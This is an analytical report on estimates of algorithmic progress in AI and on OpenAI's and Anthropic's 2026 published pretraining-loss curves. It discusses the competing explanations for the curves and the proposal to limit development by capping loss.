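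Small choices changed the measured saving considerably. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the size of the adjustments shrink more smoothly during training, which often raised a newer model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

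Hernandez and Brown then combined the two OpenAI studies. By 2018, algorithmic efficiency had grown 25-fold and the compute used in the largest training runs 300,000-fold, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for about four-fifths of that growth. They thought their method understated the contribution of algorithms, because it counts only savings made after someone first reaches a given level of performance. They guessed that scaling up DeepMind's Atari program until it could play Go might have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, a saving their method would miss. They also found faster progress in translation, where the transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute three years later.

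Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that estimates of compute savings depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. Using a formula fitted to 124 image classifiers, they calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second rate is about a 250,000-fold reduction a year. This rate is so high because early designs might never have reached 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so almost any new design that does appears to save an enormous amount.

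One formula predicts an image model's accuracy from its compute, its number of training images and its year of publication, with the year used as a proxy for better algorithms. By this estimate, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy about every nine months on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

They also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to progress. The three interact, so each one's share depends on the order in which the analyst changes them. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a recent large classifier, algorithms and compute contributed roughly equally, accounting for 42% and 44% of the improvement, while data accounted for 15%. But the split varied within that period. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement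 from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design, and only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later large model.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI led a similar study of text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and multiplied the number of parameters and the amount of data by factors that grow at a steady rate each year. A 2020 model then behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more text. They fitted about 90 versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same standard collections of text, and chose the version that best predicted models left out of the fit. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

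*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a 10-million-fold gain from physical compute. By these figures, growth in compute contributed more than algorithms did, accounting for 62% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Why compute and time are hard to separate

The 2022 and 2024 studies use a model's date as a proxy for the quality of its methods, but newer models were also trained with more compute. If every model's compute had been exactly on the trend line for its date, the data would show only the combined effect of compute and time, and no statistical method could separate the two.

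Ho and another group of colleagues combined 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the estimate of algorithmic progress depends almost entirely on how much one assumes extra compute raises a model's score.

| Assumed gain from ten times the compute | Yearly gain due to compute | Yearly gain left for better methods | Implied saving in compute per year |
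|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 units | 0.16 | 0.39 | 49× |
| 0.39 units | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× |
| 0.58 units | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.8× |

Every row fits the same trend. If a given increase in compute produces less progress, better methods must explain more of the overall progress, and each unit of progress also translates into a larger multiple of compute. The two effects compound, so a 2.5-fold difference in the first column becomes a 27-fold difference in the last.

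Models that are off the trend, such as small recent ones, make it partly possible to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute and data. But laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how this could bias the 2024 estimate. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, a regression would attribute to data some of the gains from better methods, and so understate algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with good methods instead stops at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, extra data would look less useful than it is, and the regression would overstate algorithmic progress.

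Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress. In controlled experiments, the exponent that links data to loss is about 0.37, but the study's regression put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the saving from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year. Anson Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale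 of the models in its dataset.

### Testing innovations one by one

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the compute and the method independently. Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the mathematical function inside each layer, how the model represents word order, the rescaling of values between layers, the schedule for adjusting parameters, and the optimiser, the rule for making those adjustments.

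Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the improvements overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the researchers found only a 7.9-fold saving when they compared the complete modern model directly with its predecessor. According to earlier literature, mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens might add factors of about 2, 3 and 1.6. That would bring the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

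Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in larger models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, which read text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. For each design they fitted

avoidable loss = A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute. They assumed an unavoidable loss of 1.9. The exponent b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage widens. To get avoidable loss down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. At these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute rises tenfold.

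By contrast, a transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so the improvements made since 2017 seem to save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size.

The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Extrapolated saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
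|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the corrected balance with Chinchilla. It also matters more at larger scales, because the older rule fits worse as models grow. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain, and most of their benefit appears only in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

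The total is much less certain than it appears in the table. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves had to be extrapolated across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were a quarter larger. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by leaving out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If more tuning could steepen the LSTM's curve, less of the saving would be due to the transformer. They also assumed that developers had followed the published rules for balancing model size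 and data, and nobody knows how many did.

The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust than the 3,360-fold total. It held in all of their sensitivity tests, and it explains why small experiments find so much less progress than surveys of large models. The small experiments are also evidence against the full version of Whitfill's correction, under which savings of 12% a year would compound to less than fourfold between 2012 and 2023. Even these tiny models showed a 7.9-fold saving.

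Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes its method. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency improves by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its efficiency stays about twice as high. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary transformer shows that the developer has stopped finding better methods.

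### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on old collections of text leaves out most of what developers have worked on since 2023. To measure more recent progress, Ho and colleagues used the capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They separated the effect of compute from that of time by comparing Meta's Llama models, which came in several sizes per generation. Models within a generation shared the same data and methods, so differences in capability should come from compute. Across three generations of four models each, scores rose by an average of 0.39 units for a tenfold increase in compute.

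For every other model, they then subtracted the contribution expected from its compute at that rate. The remainder measures the quality of the model's methods. Among the most capable models of each date, it rose by 0.30 units a year, equivalent to using six times as much compute. Among the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable, the yearly gain was equivalent to using nine times as much compute.

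On these figures, compute and better methods have contributed about equally to recent gains, since a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units. Methods account for a larger share here than in the 2024 study.

The estimate depends on twelve models from one company. The first two generations of Llama imply savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, because extra compute improved its scores less. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the higher figure. Allowing for all three, they gave a range from no saving to 50-fold. They also assumed that compute is worth the same whatever the method, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. They had too little data to test this assumption.

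### Why the figures run from 3-fold to 60-fold

The highest prominent estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. In each group, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for using the least compute. The median slope was a 16-fold saving per year. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's own judgment of each capability level, was 57-fold per year.

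| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, from small experiments | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× if the gap in exponents is off by a quarter |
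| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around Scher's own guess of 20× |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining. The models Scher examined had also been through later stages of training, and many reason before they answer. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. But a reasoning model uses more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training.

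Scher also measured how quickly others catch up with a model, but warned that this differs from progress at the frontier because followers know the result is possible and can train on the leader's output. The essay's example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, though that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Imitation saves compute for followers but doesn't help a laboratory that has no better model to imitate.

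Better data also accounts for part of the saving. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have improved their models mainly by replacing raw web text with material aimed at the tasks they care about. Llama 2 would probably still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Alibaba's newer Qwen3, but no benchmark includes such questions. Some of the measured saving may therefore come from no longer training models on information that nobody wants. This is still progress, but its measured size depends on what the benchmarks cover, and developers can also tune models to the benchmarks themselves.

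Noise accounts for the rest, as Scher's trend lines often go through only a handful of models. The estimated saving was 2.1-fold a year at one level of capability and about 30,000-fold at the level just below it. A critic on LessWrong suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had produced the high figures, but withdrew that objection after Scher reran the analysis without them and found the same median and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic still called the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed to match a leading open model would fall about 13-fold in the following year. The two disagreed more about how much the method could show than about how fast followers were catching up.

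*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that roughly agree, all near the bottom of the range. The halving time is 8 months in the 2024 study, 6 months in a guess by Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months based on the falling prices of open models. Since these estimates measure different things, their agreement is partly luck.

Ho's best guess in the essay is that the compute requirement falls about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2- and 50-fold. The result made him uneasy. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent changes explain most of the gap, but he was not sure their effects are large enough.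 A more direct comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, which implies that the requirement falls 2- to 5-fold a year.

It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that better algorithms have cut the compute frontier language models need to reach a given level of performance several-fold a year. The much higher estimates apply to followers, who benefit from the compute that leading developers have already used.

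### The compute that goes into finding algorithms

None of these estimates includes the compute laboratories used in experiments to find better methods. When researchers compare only final training runs, they attribute the gains from those methods entirely to algorithms. The usual split between gains from compute and gains from algorithms therefore overstates what researchers' ideas would have achieved with a fixed supply of chips.

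Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress has depended on growth in compute. A commenter in the online discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the important ideas would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error and only later told a neater story. Large tests also weed out bad ideas. According to Ho's essay, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas can fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory limited to models of that size might have tried the idea and dropped it.

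The transformer, which needed only eight GPUs, is a partial counterexample, and Gundlach and colleagues found that it beat the LSTM by a clear margin even in tiny models. Other inputs also grew over the same period. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and much of that money presumably paid for people. Measuring what experimental compute contributes would require varying it while keeping the number and skill of the researchers the same, and no study has done that.

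### Whether better algorithms reduce the need for compute

Better algorithms clearly save compute for a developer that wants to reach a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a training run that costs $400 million today will cost about $15 million in three years, even without cheaper chips. This worries people who want to regulate AI by the size of training runs. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering any compute threshold as methods improve, and that the approach would fail altogether if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

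A laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier is in a different position, because its rivals improve their methods too. Suppose two laboratories both become three times as efficient each year, and the first also increases its compute fivefold each year while the second's compute stays the same. After two years, the first has 225 times its original effective compute and the second has 9 times. The second is 25 times behind, the same gap as if neither had improved its methods. It can close that gap only with methods the first doesn't have, and such methods tend to leak to other laboratories.

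Scale dependence makes compute even more valuable. When a new method reduces the compute needed 8-fold in a small run and several hundred-fold in a large one, a laboratory with more chips benefits more from it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than a steady flow of discoveries, may have produced most of the measured algorithmic progress. If so, a limit on compute would slow progress from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. A laboratory that switched from LSTMs to transformers but got no more chips would have gained from the switch only once.

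Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. In 2026, Claude models also advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both cases are evidence against the idea that better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing, since progress should then have slowed whenever training compute stopped growing. The experiments behind that idea cover nothing after 2023 and did not test changes in data, so they may describe the transformer's rise better than the present.

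The same disagreement affects forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. In the usual model, the outcome depends on how much efficiency improves when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, even without more chips. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho expects the faster rates of progress in recent studies to raise these estimates. He expects scale dependence to lower them, because the models behind the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. He came to think a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had believed, but he still put the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within one year at about 15%.

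## Progress records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Studies of scaling and efficiency mostly rely on small experiments or on outsiders' estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its own successive large models, and Anthropic did the same twelve days later. Both sets of figures show loss falling faster in 2026 than before. Neither company published how much compute went into each model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

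### OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Base models have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling experiments. OpenAI tested 13 models on one fixed collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

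overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The last two columns of the table follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Bits needed to store each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
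| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

The last column matters to Pachocki's argument because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to the tokens it assigns a high probability. With the 0.76 model, OpenAI could store its test code in 23% less space than with GPT-3.5. Pachocki believes that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly make use of it. If he is right, the rate at which compressors improve is the best guide to how AI will develop.

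Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure and agree on limits based on it. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Publishing the figures helped competitors see where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

Loss did not fall steadily between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, whose gains came from later training and longer answers. Measured by loss alone, the company made hardly any progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5.

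### A sevenfold change in slope

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures within two days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio of the two rates is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

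A model starting at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range in five to six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one.

Still, the straight line before 2026 describes the data poorly. At 0.022 a year, it falls by less than 0.1 between GPT-3.5 and the break, and GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08. So loss dropped once, early on, and then stayed roughly flat except for GPT-4.5. The 2026 fall also looks steeper than it would if one tracked OpenAI's best loss to date, because the first part of it only brought new models back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025.

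The chart's dates are another weakness, because it places models by when OpenAI released or evaluated them, which can be long after pretraining finished. If OpenAI released its recent models sooner after pretraining than its earlier ones, the points from 2026 would be too close together and the slope too steep. With 13 models, a few such shifts could affect the slope, though they would have to be large to remove a sevenfold difference.

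Under scaling laws, loss should fall by less each year if compute grows at a steady exponential rate. Suppose a model's avoidable loss is 0.30 and each year's growth in compute removes a quarter of what remains. Loss then falls by 0.075 in the first year, 0.056 in the second and 0.042 in the third. For loss to fall faster, either compute or the efficiency of the methods has to grow faster than before.

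But that assumes OpenAI was already on the curve. By the 2020 formula, a loss of 0.91 should fall by about 0.07 in a year if compute grows fivefold, and by about 0.12 if better methods also reduce the compute needed threefold. These figures are rough because the formula describes web text, not OpenAI's code. Even so, the flat years look at least as strange as the fast one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year in the flat years, far below both estimates, and by 0.156 in the fast year, only a little above the higher estimate.

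### Delayed work, better research or a faulty measure

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the flat years occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that it then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also kept adding chips during that time, so it had a lot of compute that pretraining wasn't using. Five or six months seem to have passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which leaves time for more than one increase in scale, especially if the runs overlapped.

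gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticised METR for leaving it out. It fits what is known about OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was lower. OpenAI then went back to a smaller run for GPT-5. A company that stops increasing its pretraining compute should see its loss level off, and it should see a sharp fall when it starts again.

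gw's explanation still involves better methods, since two years of unused research counts as algorithmic progress. It implies that the progress happened earlier, and it makes the new rate less likely to last long, because OpenAI can use up the backlog only once.

Another possibility is that research itself has sped up. Pachocki wrote that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, comparable to the recent advances in mathematics. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. The loss figures would look much the same whether AI was already speeding up pretraining research in 2026 or gw is right.

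Part of the break could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects the break is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the test collection is small. Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their general improvement.

A change in tokens could also distort the figures. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one contains more text. Suppose a model has a total loss of 910 on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If the new system divides the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 0.96 per token. The switch could therefore have hidden some improvement after GPT-4, making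 the flat period look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain a sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since changed to shorter tokens.

OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing a few more numbers.

| Explanation | What OpenAI's data would look like | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining compute, after a delay | Compute per model is flat until late 2025, then jumps | Pretraining compute and start date of each run |
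| Better methods | Loss falls even between runs of similar size | The same, plus small models trained with old and new methods |
| A stock of unused methods | Small test models improve steadily from 2023, but large models only in 2026 | Dates and results of small experiments |
| More code in training | The break is much weaker on ordinary prose | Loss on several kinds of text, and the share of code in training |
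| A change of tokens | The break shrinks when loss is measured per character | Loss per character |

Compute per model is the most important of these, because without it nobody can distinguish between the first two explanations. Most of the others affect only the size of the break. Results from 2027 will also help. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow that year, whereas faster research would keep it going.

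### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. One likely reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat.

That difference is evidence for gw's account. If an industry-wide change in research had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic would probably have had a similar one. A long pause followed by a rush is easier to explain by what happened inside one company. A smaller, general speed-up is still possible, and could explain why Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened.

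The levels of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies tested their models on different collections of text. Code with many repeated patterns is easier to predict than unusual prose, so two models that each have a loss of 0.8 on different collections may not be equally good. Differences in how the models divide text into tokens also make the losses harder to compare. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since the same improvement can lower loss more on one kind of text than on another.

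Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which according to Kaplan brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. In the clearest case, Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

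Lorica gives the two scores without naming the index. They fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kaplan also used the ECI to measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's internal version of the index, often called the AECI, uses a separate scale, so its scores can't be compared with ECI scores.

Before reasoning models, the rate of improvement was 6 points a year, so a gain of 22 points would have taken more than three and a half years.

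### Capability scores over the same period

Progress on the ECI sped up well before progress on OpenAI's loss did. The best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and by about 14 points a year after September 2024. OpenAI's loss was flat for most of that later period.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the acceleration was real. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the results up to a cut-off date and checked how well it predicted the next six months of results, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve merely because it fits results that are already known.

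Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, and an index of mathematics tests. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports the claim that progress sped up more strongly than it supports any exact rate. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year, instead of 14.

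The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

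METR found no second acceleration after the break in February 2026, either in the ECI or in its own capability index, although one would be expected if lower loss makes models more capable. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs as well as in how well they predict text. Both indexes let models write at length before answering. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better base models in 2026. Capability could then rise at a fairly steady pace while loss first stays flat and then drops. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. It is plausible and fits the GPT-4o and o3 scores, but testing it would require results for the same models at several fixed output lengths.

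The index could also obscure a change. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that capability indexes may tend towards straight lines because people write new tests in response to the latest models.

Capability growth at Anthropic seems to have sped up again. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

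In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist interprets the same history differently. Split by company, the ECI shows that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic's speedup came from the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had adopted earlier, and AI assistance had little to do with it. This has the advantage of explaining both speedups the same way. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its speedup, so the explanation depends on how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did and when, which the company hasn't published.

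### Loss as a limit on development

Much of the debate over these figures concerned Pachocki's proposed limits, which would work only if loss is a good measure of a model's capability. Pachocki named four difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting loss to evaluations that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. No one can reliably predict what a model at a given loss will be able to do, either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

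Ivanov measured how much progress happens at a fixed loss, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, measured as log-perplexity. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss.

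If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of them. Makers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed models, which might raise their scores without lowering their loss, but the leading companies have no stronger models to train on. Companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would also put more effort into all other parts of development.

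Ivanov did answer one of Ord's objections, at least for open models. After correcting for differences in tokens, Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and got much the same result each time. Loss on code can therefore be a fair substitute for loss in general, but Ivanov tested many companies' models, and OpenAI's own training mix might still have changed enough to matter.

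Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but think other ways of slowing down would be better. They point out that a developer could cheat by making a capable model look bad at prediction. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has an infinite loss on ordinary text because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as training on a different objective or on data that makes the model slightly worse at prediction. A binding limit would give developers a reason to cheat, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its old models look bad, so it probably didn't manipulate its published curve.

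Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them in large runs, and that progress could jump once someone lifted or broke the limit. According to Lorica, Kaplan raised a similar concern in reply and added that a limit would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve already shows a small jump of this kind, caused by a failure to scale up rather than by a limit.

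### How little the records show about compute

OpenAI's figures don't allow readers to calculate a return on investment by dividing the fall in loss by the growth in compute. By the 2020 formula, lowering loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The following three histories would all produce the same point on OpenAI's chart.

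| Training compute of the 0.76 model | Growth in compute since GPT-4 | Saving from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 37× | none |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6× | 6× |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | none | 37× |

In the first case, compute accounted for all of the improvement. In the last, OpenAI could have kept its training run the same size and spent its money on research. The disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes the lower rows more plausible for Anthropic, but it doesn't provide figures for OpenAI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show progress per operation instead of progress over time, but it would still combine the effects of methods and scale unless OpenAI also trained some models with old methods.

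METR has seen such figures for Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration. It also states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion largely on trust and cannot check how large the margin was. METR's judgement still deserves weight, because it had no obvious interest in playing down compute.

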